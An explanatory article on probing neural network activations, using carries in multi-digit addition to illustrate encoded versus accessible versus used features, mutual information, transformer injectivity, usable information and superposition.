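# Probing a neural network's activations to find out whether it represents a feature

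## What it means to look for a feature inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Anyone with access to the network can read every intermediate number, but the numbers have no labels, because training sets the network's weights and nobody assigns meanings to the results. Probing is a common way to find out what some of these numbers represent. A researcher picks a property, records some of the intermediate numbers on many inputs, and trains a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the property from them. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the numbers contain information about the property. Researchers have disagreed for years about what else a probe's success shows.

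To work out 47 + 38 on paper, a person adds 7 and 8, writes down 5, carries a 1 into the tens column, and adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. A network that adds two-digit numbers may or may not compute a carry to reach the same answer, 85.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

An activation is the number that a unit in a network produces for a given input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with the input. The units form layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before it.

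Most language models are transformers, a design that processes text as a row of tokens (words, pieces of words, or short groups of digits). At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, write one layer's work as two additions, leaving out some rescaling:

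h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the MLP, a small network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Since every step is an addition, the residual stream after layer ℓ equals the original token vectors plus everything the layers up to ℓ have added. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so the residual stream is a natural place to look for features.

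A network may also represent a feature at some token positions and not others. In a model that generates text from left to right, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the text "47 + 38 =", the activations at the token "47" cannot depend on the 38, so no layer can represent the carry at that position.

### Features, and features of a procedure

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that takes different values on different inputs. It is a function: "the carry out of the units column" has the value 1 for 47 + 38 and 0 for 42 + 31. An algorithmic feature is a feature that is also an intermediate quantity of some procedure for the task. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, states the schoolbook procedure exactly. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0; let a and b be the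 digits in a column, and c the carry that enters it, with c₀ = 0. Then

r = a + b + c,  result digit = r mod 10,  next carry = ⌊r / 10⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 47 + 38 the units column gives r = 15, so the result digit is 5 and the next carry is 1. The tens column gives r = 8. The result digits turn up in the answer. The carries turn up nowhere in the text unless the model writes out its working, so a researcher who wants them has to look inside.

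The carry is an algorithmic feature because it belongs to a particular procedure, and most tasks can be done by several procedures. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained small transformers to near-perfect addition and found that schoolbook carrying, right to left, described them poorly. The models write the leftmost digit first. For 47 + 58 = 105, that digit depends on the units column, because the tens digits sum to 9 and reach 10 only with a carry from the units. Quirke and colleagues therefore propose a procedure that gives each column one of three values: no carry if the digits sum to 8 or less, a carry if they sum to 10 or more, and "uncertain" if they sum to exactly 9. The model then uses the columns to the right to resolve the uncertain ones. A probe for the ordinary yes-or-no carry would miss this three-way distinction.

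Choosing which feature to look for can thus mean choosing between theories of how the network works. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) compared two strategies that small recurrent networks, which take in one word at a time, might use for bracketed sums such as (5 − (2 + 3)). One strategy sets the 5 aside when the inner bracket opens and starts again, so its running result after the "2" is 2. A cumulative strategy applies each number at once, so its result at the same point is 5 − 2 = 3. They trained classifiers to test both strategies' predictions against the networks' hidden states, which matched the cumulative strategy more closely.

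"Feature" has a second use that causes a good deal of confusion. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* borrows a distinction from the philosophy of cognitive science between a representation's content, the property it is about, and its vehicle, the thing inside the system that carries the content. It points out that influential interpretability papers use the word for both, so that features are sometimes dog snouts and sometimes directions in activation space. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, which makes it a vehicle, whereas under the definition above a feature is a content. For example, the carry is a content, and its vehicle would be a direction in the residual stream at the "=" token along which the vector moves further when there is a carry. One content can have several vehicles in different layers, so finding one vehicle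 does not show where else the network keeps the same information.

### A probing study, step by step

By 2015 researchers were already training classifiers on word vectors to see which grammatical properties they contained. The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which placed linear classifiers at every layer of image-recognition networks. It compared them to thermometers because they take readings at many places without affecting the network. Many more such studies followed over the next few years, as did criticism of them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed both and set out the parts of an experiment: an original model with its training data, a probe, a labelled dataset for the probe, and a measure of performance. The score depends on all of these, not just on the network.

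Dalton's study of addition follows Olmo-3-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, through three successive stages of post-training. It probes only the versions produced by the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, and by the last.

The first step is to name the feature, which here is the carry entering a given column. Belinkov notes that a probe can test only for properties that somebody has thought of beforehand.

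The observation set comes next, and consists of the activations to read and the inputs on which to read them. Dalton read the residual stream after each of the model's 32 layers, at positions including the last token of the question, several points in the model's written reasoning, and the digits of the answer. The inputs were sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers, balanced for the number of carries. Balance matters because a probe trained and tested on sums with hardly any carries would have almost nothing to learn from and could score well by always predicting "no carry".

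The researcher then runs the network on each sum and stores the chosen activations as one row of a table. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

Each row needs a label. For addition, the labels are easy to get because each carry can be calculated from the equation. But these labels describe the correct computation, and the network may have made a mistake. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) trains separate probes for the true digit and the digit the model predicts. When the model's digit is one too low, the paper infers that the internal carry was missing, assuming the model added the column's digits correctly. A probe that outputs "no carry" for such a sum contradicts the label but may correctly describe what the network computed.

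Then the researcher trains the probe. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and, for a yes-or-no feature, checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. As a made-up example, suppose the observation set holds two activations, training produces weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, and the threshold is zero. If 47 + 38 produces activations of 0.8 and 0.1, the total is 1.6 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.0, so the probe predicts a carry. If 42 + 31 produces activations of 0.1 and 0.6, the total is −0.9, so the probe predicts no carry. A probe's decoder class is the set of functions that training can choose from. Linear functions are one such class, and two-layer networks are a larger one.

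The last step is to test the probes on sums not used in training. Dalton fitted 7,744 linear classifiers, or probes, one for each combination of model version, feature, column, type of position and layer. At the last token of the question, the probes for the incoming carry were right 71 percent of the time in the earlier version and 74 percent in the later one, averaged over layers. Always guessing the more common answer would have scored 57 percent. Two thirds of the way through the written reasoning, the probes' accuracy was only 57 percent in the earlier version and 61 percent in the later one.

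*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports much higher probe accuracy for the same feature. On three-digit sums with equal numbers of carries and non-carries, accuracy began to climb around layer 14 and came close to 100 percent by layer 19. The studies used different inputs and built their datasets differently, so the gap does not show that one network represents carries and the other doesn't. Dalton's probes had to fit a weight for each of several thousand activations using at most 192 training problems, which probably lowered their accuracy.

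### Encoded, accessible, used

To say that a network "represents" the carry can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that the activations encode the carry, meaning that some decoder, of any kind, can predict it better from the observed activations than is possible without them. This claim is only about information, and it can be nearly trivial. The carry is a function of the two numbers in the question, so any activations from which one could reconstruct the question also encode the carry and every other fact about the sum. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, to show that a later layer never contains more information about the input than an earlier one.

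Alain and Bengio's linear probes did better at deeper layers. In ResNet-50, a network for classifying photographs, the probes' error fell from 94 percent after the first block of layers to 31 percent after the last. The layers had changed the form of the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion beside a printout of raw computer data. The printout holds more information, but only the picture would help someone escape the lion.

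A feature is accessible if a decoder from a stated class reads it to a stated accuracy. If two activations equal the units digits a and b, a linear probe can read the carry perfectly by checking whether a + b − 9.5 is above zero. The activations also fully encode whether a + b is odd, but reading this perfectly requires a probe from a larger class. A linear probe's weighted sum would have to fall on one side of the threshold for the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) and on the other side for (0, 1) and (1, 0). That is impossible because, for any weights, the sums for the first two pairs add up to the same number as the sums for the other two.

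The strongest of the three claims is that the network uses the feature, meaning that changing the encoded value changes the output as the feature's role predicts. If Olmo uses a carry to add 47 and 38, switching that carry off inside the network should turn 85 into 75. Only an intervention, a deliberate change to activations during a run, can test this. Dalton tried three kinds of intervention, and none reliably produced the predicted answers. But when Quirke and colleagues swapped only the deciding carry in their small transformers, exactly the answer digit that depended on it flipped.

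*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues published in September 2026, distinguishes six levels of claim. Encoded, accessible and used correspond to L1, L2 and L5.

| Level | Claim | What it would mean for the carry |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder beats a stated predictor that ignores the activations | The activations help to predict the carry |
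| L2, accessibility | A decoder from a stated class recovers the value within a stated tolerance | A linear probe reads the carry almost without error |
| L3, identification | The direction that carries the feature can be recovered from the activations | The direction found is the one along which the network writes the carry |
| L4, functional substitution | A reconstruction of the activations can replace them without changing behaviour | Sums come out the same when later layers receive the reconstruction |
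| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature moves behaviour through the claimed pathway | Switching the carry off turns 85 into 75 |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the effects of changes that it was not fitted to | A theory of how the network carries forecasts its errors under new interventions |

A claim at L2 must specify a tolerance, ε. Shi and colleagues measure recovery by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the feature's variance, and require R² to be at least 1 − ε. An accuracy of 74 percent on the carry supports L1 but falls well short of L2 for any strict ε.

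Meeting a higher level does not necessarily imply meeting the lower ones. A decoder may read a feature's values accurately even though several different sets of directions fit the activations, which satisfies L2 but not L3. A substitute may preserve a network's behaviour but compute it differently, which satisfies L4 but not L6. In the survey's grading, a successful probe supports L1 or L2 at most.

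Researchers disagree even about what to call the lowest level, L1. Shi and colleagues call it "representation". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) holds that if activations at a layer predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request, one can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's 2023 criteria, which also require that the system use the information for its task. Dalton's result for the carry therefore counts as representation on the first definition but does not yet qualify on the other two. This disagreement is about terminology rather than the network, and stating which claim one means resolves most of it.

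### What success shows, and what failure shows

Early studies took a probe's success as a sign of the quality of the activations, of how readable the information was, or of how the network did its task. Belinkov observes that they often left these terms undefined. A moderate score can mean very little. Suppose a decoder predicts whether two units digits produce a carry when added, but has access to only one of them, and all digits are equally likely. If that digit is k, then k of the ten possible partners produce a carry. Predicting the likelier outcome for each k is right 75 percent of the time, against 55 percent for always predicting "no carry". A layer that merely retains one digit of the question would thus yield a score much like those in Dalton's study. The comparison is rough, because Dalton's sums did not have uniformly random digits, but it shows why a score above the majority guess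 is weak evidence that the network has computed anything. Better baselines can rule out explanations of this sort, and interventions can test whether the network uses the information.

A low probe score does not prove that the network lacks the property, though the early literature often read it that way. Barez and colleagues list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing, since the probe may not be expressive enough. Dalton's probes for the result digits are an example. At the last token of the question, they were right about 23 percent of the time, below the 25 percent for always guessing the most common digit. Yet on a sample of 100 two- and four-digit sums, the same two versions of Olmo gave 99 and 98 correct answers with no written reasoning, so the network must compute the digits somewhere. The low score does not distinguish among three possible explanations: the network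 may compute the digits only at later positions, as it writes the answer; it may have them at the observed position in a form that no linear probe can read; or the training set may have been too small for a probe that has to choose among ten digits.

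## What the observed activations must contain

Let O(x) be the observed activations on an input x, and let F(x) be the value of the feature. A decoder that computes F from O without error exists exactly when no two inputs have the same O but different F. A decoder receives only O, so it must give the same answer for both inputs in such a pair, and at least one of those answers is wrong. If there is no such pair, each value of O goes with only one value of F, and a lookup table from O to F makes no errors.

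The activations at the token "47" in "47 + 38 =" fail this condition for the carry, because they are the same in "47 + 11 =", where the units column produces no carry.

For a real network, the lookup table would usually be far too large to build. The condition determines only whether a decoder exists, not how to find one.

### Partial reading

Many observation sets fail the exact condition but still help to predict the feature. Information theory measures how much they help. The entropy of F is the uncertainty about its value before anyone looks at the activations:

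H(F) = −Σ p(f) log₂ p(f)

Here p(f) is the share of inputs on which F has the value f. A yes-or-no feature that is true on half the inputs has an entropy of 1 bit, and a feature that never changes has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(F | O) is the uncertainty that remains once O is known. To compute it, take the inputs that share a value of O, work out the entropy of F among them, and average over all values of O, weighted by how often each occurs. The mutual information is the difference:

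I(F; O) = H(F) − H(F | O)

The mutual information between the observed activations O and the feature F equals the feature's entropy, H(F), when O determines F, and it is zero when the two are statistically independent. In the weakest sense, activations encode a feature when this mutual information is above zero.

The decoder in the earlier example receives only one of two random units digits. A carry has a probability of 0.45, so its entropy is 0.993 bits. Once one digit is known, the remaining entropy averages 0.709 bits across that digit's possible values, so the mutual information between the digit and the carry is about 0.284 bits.

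O can carry information about a feature without raising a probe's accuracy. Suppose the feature is true on 10 percent of inputs, and O divides the inputs into two halves, with the feature true on 5 percent of one and 15 percent of the other. The mutual information is about 0.02 bits, but the best guess is "no" in both halves, so the probe cannot be more accurate than always guessing "no". Scoring the probabilities the probe assigns would reveal the difference between the halves.

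Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use a probe's cross-entropy to estimate mutual information. The cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the true value. Apart from sampling error in the test set, it equals H(F | O) plus a non-negative term for the mismatch between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. Subtracting it from H(F) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A poor probe gives a loose bound, which can be zero or negative even when the activations determine the feature completely. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers measuring information should use the best-performing probe available, however complex, despite the common preference for simple ones.

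### Why later processing cannot add information

The data-processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio used to compare layers, states that for any function c,

I(F; c(O)) ≤ I(F; O)

A decoder can do anything with O that another decoder can do with c(O), because it can apply c first. Inputs that give the same value of O also give the same value of c(O), so applying c cannot separate them, though it may merge different values of O.

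When applied to a network's layers, the inequality covers the complete set of activations at all token positions, but a single position can gain information in later layers. Before the first attention step, the vector at the "=" token depends only on that token and its place in the text. Attention can then bring in information about both numbers, which was already present at other positions. If a probe at "=" improves from one layer to the next, the reason may simply be that this information has reached the "=" position.

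### A split bit and a collision

A feature can be absent from every part of an observation set and still be present in the whole. Let z be a fair yes-or-no bit that a network has to store. It stores a random bit a, independent of z, in one activation and b = a XOR z in another, where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they agree. The four possible cases are equally likely:

| z | a | b = a XOR z |
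|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Among the rows with a = 0, z is 0 once and 1 once. The same is true among the rows with a = 1, those with b = 0, and those with b = 1, so I(z; a) = 0 and I(z; b) = 0. But z = a XOR b, so the pair determines z and I(z; a, b) = 1 bit. A researcher who examines the two activations one at a time will find no information about z, with any decoder and any amount of data.

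Ordinary addition splits information in this way. Let a be 1 if the first number is odd and 0 if it is even, and define b the same way for the second number. The sum is odd exactly when a XOR b = 1. If both numbers are random, neither token vector alone helps to predict whether the sum is odd, but the two together determine it. A network could also split z across n activations, with n − 1 random bits and a last bit chosen so that the XOR of all n equals z. Any n − 1 of these bits would be useless for predicting z, so testing every pair of neurons would miss a three-way split.

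Reading more activations solves the problem of the split bit. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the problem lies in how the layer stores its features. Three features share a layer of two activations, and each adds its value along its own direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two directions:

w₁ = (1, 0),  w₂ = (−½, √3/2),  w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If only the first feature is active, with value t, the vector is t·w₁. Its dot products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Replacing the negative numbers with zero recovers all three features exactly. But w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = (0, 0), so the vector is zero both when all three features are active with the same value and when none is active. No decoder can separate these two cases, because their observed activations are the same.

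How much this matters depends on the inputs. If each feature is simply on or off, the eight possible combinations produce seven different vectors. Only "all" and "none" collide, since both produce the zero vector, so no decoder can always tell them apart. But if each feature is on for 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, all three are on for one input in a million, and none is on for about 97 percent. A decoder that outputs "none" for the zero vector will then almost never be wrong. On a dataset in which the three features often occur together, the same decoder would often be wrong.

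### What to record

Because information about a feature can be split across activations, an observation set must include all the activations that are needed jointly, and a single decoder must receive them together. Using separate probes for each neuron or token position does not meet this condition, no matter how many probes there are.

The usual advice is to read a feature after the network has computed it and before the network discards it. Waiting for the computation is necessary only if the result is meant to show something about what the network itself computes. The token vectors for 47 and 38 already determine the carry before the network does any arithmetic, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could do the addition itself. Reading the feature before it is discarded matters because a network may stop using the carry once it has computed the tens digit. If the complete activations at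 some layer no longer separate inputs with a carry from inputs without one, the data-processing inequality implies that no later layer can restore the difference.

Precision also limits what an observation set can contain. Shi and colleagues count at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinguishable combinations when each of m activations lies between −R and R and a reader can distinguish only values at least δ apart. For example, two activations between −1 and 1, read in steps of 0.5, allow 5² = 25 combinations, which is too few to identify which of the 100 possible pairs of units digits occurred but enough to store the carry.

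Finally, the inputs must vary in the right way. A feature that has the same value on every input has zero entropy, so its mutual information with anything is zero. A feature that always varies together with a rival is a different problem. Suppose every sum in a dataset has a carry exactly when its first number ends in 5 or more. Activations that contain only the first number would then predict the carry perfectly. With G as the rival, here the first number's units digit, the useful quantity is the information that O adds once G is known:

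I(F; O | G) = H(F | G) − H(F | O, G)

In this dataset G determines the carry, so H(F | G) = 0 and F has no variation left to measure once G is known. Adding sums such as 47 + 11 and 42 + 39 fixes this, because the digit then no longer determines the carry.

### The last token determines the prompt

An observation set can meet all the conditions for exact reading even if the network hasn't computed the feature. This is the normal situation in decoder-only transformers, which generate text from left to right. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

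The theorem covers decoder-only transformers with at least one attention head in each block, a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. The transformer's components must be real-analytic, meaning that near every point they equal a power series. The common smooth activation functions meet this condition, but ReLU does not because it has a kink at zero. The initial weights must be drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the initial weights.

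The proof starts with two fixed prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. A single setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. For example, if the prompts differ at an earlier token, an attention head can be set to copy information from the first place where they differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same last-token vector. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the same holds for all pairs. A gradient step can distort the space of weights, but the proof shows that it almost surely cannot move the weights into the set where two prompts share a vector.

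The last-token vector therefore determines every function of the prompt. At the end of "47 + 38 =", it determines the carry, whether the sum is prime, and how many letters the answer has when written in French. This is true even before training, when the weights are random and the network cannot add. The mutual information between the vector and the carry is already at its maximum then, so that mutual information cannot be evidence that training taught the network to carry.

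Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in existing models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest together and appended every token of the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. Their algorithm SIPIT recovers a prompt from the vectors at all positions of one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and goes on to the next. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they give no efficient method for it.

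From this they conclude that if a probe fails, the cause is not missing information. This is true when the feature is a function of the prompt and the probe reads the complete last-token vector. It does not hold for a few selected neurons, the output of one attention head, or a token in the middle of the prompt, which may all lack the information the probe needs. Dalton's low-scoring probes for the result digits read the complete vector at the last token of the question. If the theorem's assumptions hold for Olmo, that vector determined every digit despite the probes' low scores. The theorem does not establish whether Olmo had already worked out the digits.

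Pimentel and colleagues had made an earlier form of the argument about BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once. They assumed that no two words in context ever receive the same vector. Their grounds were informal: there are only countably many sentences, while the space of vectors is uncountable, so a coincidence would be infinitely unlikely. Given this assumption, one can recover the sentence S from its vectors BERT(S). For any grammatical property T, the data-processing inequality then applies in both directions:

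I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and we don't need an experiment to establish this. Nikolaou and colleagues prove the uniqueness assumption for decoder-only transformers, including trained ones. Their theorem does not cover BERT, which has a different design.

### What finite precision changes

Both arguments treat activations as exact real numbers. Computers store only a limited number of digits, which Pimentel and colleagues set aside in a footnote. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) accounts for this limit explicitly and assumes that rounding the input vectors to some fine grid does not change a transformer's output. Under this assumption, only finitely many inputs of a given length are distinguishable.

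Counting proves that some long prompts must collide, meaning that they produce the same last-token vector. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) notes that a state of d numbers with b bits each holds at most d × b bits. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations in its residual stream at each position, so at 16 bits each, the last-token vector holds at most 65,536 bits. One token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes almost 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,860 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible vectors. Most of those prompts are gibberish, and the count does not show that any two sensible ones collide. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) uses a similar count to show that collisions are unavoidable in recurrent models, which compress all earlier input into one state of fixed size. A transformer also keeps the vectors at all earlier positions, so its complete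 activations grow with the prompt.

For shorter prompts, whether the vectors stay distinct after rounding depends on how far apart they lie. Von Strauss (2025) shows in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that if the smallest distance between any two vectors in a set is m, they all remain distinct as long as no vector moves by m/2 or more. For Llama's 4,096 activations, this guarantees that no two vectors collide if the rounding step is below m/64. Von Strauss tested rounding on prompts drawn from 100,000 texts. The vectors of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no collisions at full precision or at 8 bits per activation, but 1,713 pairs collided at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights. The two results are compatible because coarse weights change the function a network computes without rounding its activations to a few levels.

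Real training also differs from the training the theorem assumes. Von Strauss extends the result to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but points out that the proof does not cover clipping or low-precision updates. The theorem is therefore a strong reason to expect distinct vectors in a real model, and the collision searches support this for prompts of ordinary length.

### Information that is there but hard to read

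In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried to reconstruct ten-token prompts from the last layer of GPT-2 by gradient search. They recovered 66.9 percent of the prompts exactly with their standard settings, and 97.5 percent with more search steps and five times as many candidate tokens. Another method, SIPIT, recovered all of the prompts on which they compared the methods. These gains came from better reading procedures, since GPT-2's activations contained the same information throughout.

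The information can also be fragile. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) trained a network to reconstruct prompts from GPT-2's hidden states, and it recovered 94 percent of the prompts exactly. Bell then added noise, putting more on activations whose changes affect the model's predictions less, and the same network recovered none.

Interventions do not help if the decoder is unrestricted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied a method that matches a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm, swaps values between inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They prove that if the map between activations and variables can be any invertible function, then every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that each layer keeps different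 inputs distinct. In their experiments, language models with random weights got a perfect score for matching an algorithm on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right one of two names.

Pimentel and colleagues therefore proposed studying how easily a property can be extracted, and their own experiments show why. They estimated how much information about parts of speech is in vectors from BERT and from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. If BERT's vectors determine the word, they must contain at least as much of this information as the word alone. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimates were slightly lower for BERT than for fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, from which a probe could not learn to extract all the information.

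*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) includes this limit in its measure. It replaces the true probabilities with the beliefs of a learner who has seen a certain amount of data, and measures how much the activations improve that learner's predictions. This quantity does not obey the data-processing inequality, so a layer that computes the carry and stores it plainly can raise the quantity even though the question already contained everything needed to work out the carry.

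## What a simple probe can and cannot read out

Researchers usually limit a probe to a small class of functions, most often linear ones, because an unrestricted decoder could do the addition itself. If a linear probe succeeds, any part of the computation that a weighted sum cannot do must have happened before the probe reads the activations.

A linear probe also reads activations much as the network itself does. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations it receives and then applies a nonlinear function, so it can detect a linearly readable feature in one step. Linear probes also need fewer training examples than larger probes.

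Because a linear probe is simple, it can miss features that the activations completely determine, including some that a slightly larger probe would easily read out.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limit on the decoder into the measure of information. Let V be a set of decoders, each of which turns the activations O into probabilities for the values of the feature F. V must also contain decoders that ignore the activations and always give the same probabilities. Write H_V(F | O) for the lowest cross-entropy that any decoder in V can reach, and H_V(F) for the lowest it can reach without seeing the activations. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

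I_V(O → F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F | O)

If V contains every possible function, this is the ordinary mutual information. For a smaller V it is still never negative, and it is zero when O and F are independent.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But if V contains only ordinary language-processing functions, the encrypted message has almost no usable information until it is decrypted. V-information therefore does not obey the data-processing inequality, because processing can put information into a form that the decoders in V can use.

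If a feature has numerical values and V consists of linear predictions with Gaussian errors of variance 1/2, then the V-information, calculated with natural logarithms, equals the R² of the best linear probe times the variance of the feature. This R² therefore measures usable information.

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), Fel, Béthune and colleagues used linear V-information to track 10,000 features through a ResNet-50. They extracted the features from the layer before the output and measured how well linear probes could read each one from earlier layers. Colour features such as grass and sky were among the simplest, meaning that probes could read them through most of the network. Whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex and became readable only near the end. The measure assumes, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge, that each layer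 makes a feature as linearly readable as possible. If some layers hold a feature in a nonlinear form, the measure overstates how much computation the feature needs.

### Two features in one activation

Shi and colleagues work through a case small enough to solve exactly. Let f₁ and f₂ be independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let a layer with a single activation store both as

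h = f₁ − f₂

A linear reading of f₁ has the form c + w·h. Its best possible R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Because the features are independent,

Var(f₁) = p(1 − p),  Var(h) = 2p(1 − p),  Cov(f₁, h) = Var(f₁) = p(1 − p)

R² = Cov(f₁, h)² / (Var(f₁) · Var(h)) = 1/2

The probability p cancels, so the best linear reading explains exactly half the variance of f₁ and half the variance of f₂, however rare the features are.

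The ReLU decoder, which replaces negative numbers with zero, predicts f₁ as max(0, h). It is wrong only when both features are active, which has probability p². Its mean squared error is therefore p², and

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This tends to 1 as the features become rarer. At p = 0.1 it is 0.89, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.99. (Above p = 1/3 the two features are active together so often that the straight line does better.) With p = 0.01, the best linear reading is 0.01 + h/2, and the four cases look like this:

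| Active features | Share of inputs | h | True f₁ | Linear reading | ReLU reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Only f₁ | 0.99% | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Only f₂ | 0.99% | −1 | 0 | −0.49 | 0 |
| Both | 0.01% | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The true value of f₁ stays at 0 as h goes from −1 to 0 and then rises to 1. A straight line has the same slope on both sides of h = 0, so it cannot fit both parts exactly.

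The R² ceiling of 0.5 applies to a linear probe that estimates the value of f₁. A linear probe that classifies f₁ as present or absent can use a threshold of h = 0.5, and it then makes the same errors as the ReLU decoder, on one input in 10,000. The same activation can thus yield an R² of 0.5 and an accuracy of 99.99 percent. If the features could take any value between 0 and 1, a threshold could not recover the value of f₁, but the ReLU would still return it exactly whenever only one feature was active.

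### XOR

A linear probe does even worse on XOR. Let two activations hold independent fair bits a and b, and let F = a XOR b. F is 1 half the time whether a is 0 or 1, so it has zero covariance with a, and likewise with b. The best linear estimate of F is therefore the constant 1/2, which explains none of F's variance.

No threshold gets all four cases right, as the argument about odd and even sums showed, but one can get three. The rule "yes if a + b > 0.5" computes OR, which matches XOR on (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) and differs only on (1, 1). A probe trained in the usual way, by minimising cross-entropy, doesn't find even this rule, because cross-entropy is lowest when both weights are zero and every input gets a probability of one half.

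For logistic probes, which turn a weighted sum into a probability, the usable information about F is thus 0 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this combination in general terms as the result of a highly nonlinear encoding. One extra neuron is enough to change it. ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and

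a XOR b = a + b − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

Once a layer contains this neuron alongside a and b, a linear probe reads F perfectly, and the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

Such a neuron can also arise by chance. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of input features a and b linearly readable, as long as only a few features are active at once. For an error of ε, the width needs to grow only as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. If a and b are also still linearly readable, so is their XOR. A linear probe can therefore succeed on a feature that training never taught the network to compute.

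### Many features in one layer

A language model probably has to keep track of far more features than it has dimensions in any one layer. Superposition is the storage of such a surplus along overlapping directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that the common claim that models store features "linearly" combines two separate claims. The first, linear representation, is about how the layer writes its features. Each feature i has a direction aᵢ, and the activations are the sum of all directions, weighted by the features' values zᵢ:

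h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

The second, linear accessibility, is about reading them back. It requires a probe vector bᵢ for each feature whose dot product with h comes within a tolerance ε of zᵢ. Substituting the sum gives

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

The second term is interference, the error that other active features add to the reading. Accurate reading needs bᵢ·aᵢ close to 1 and every bᵢ·aⱼ close to 0.

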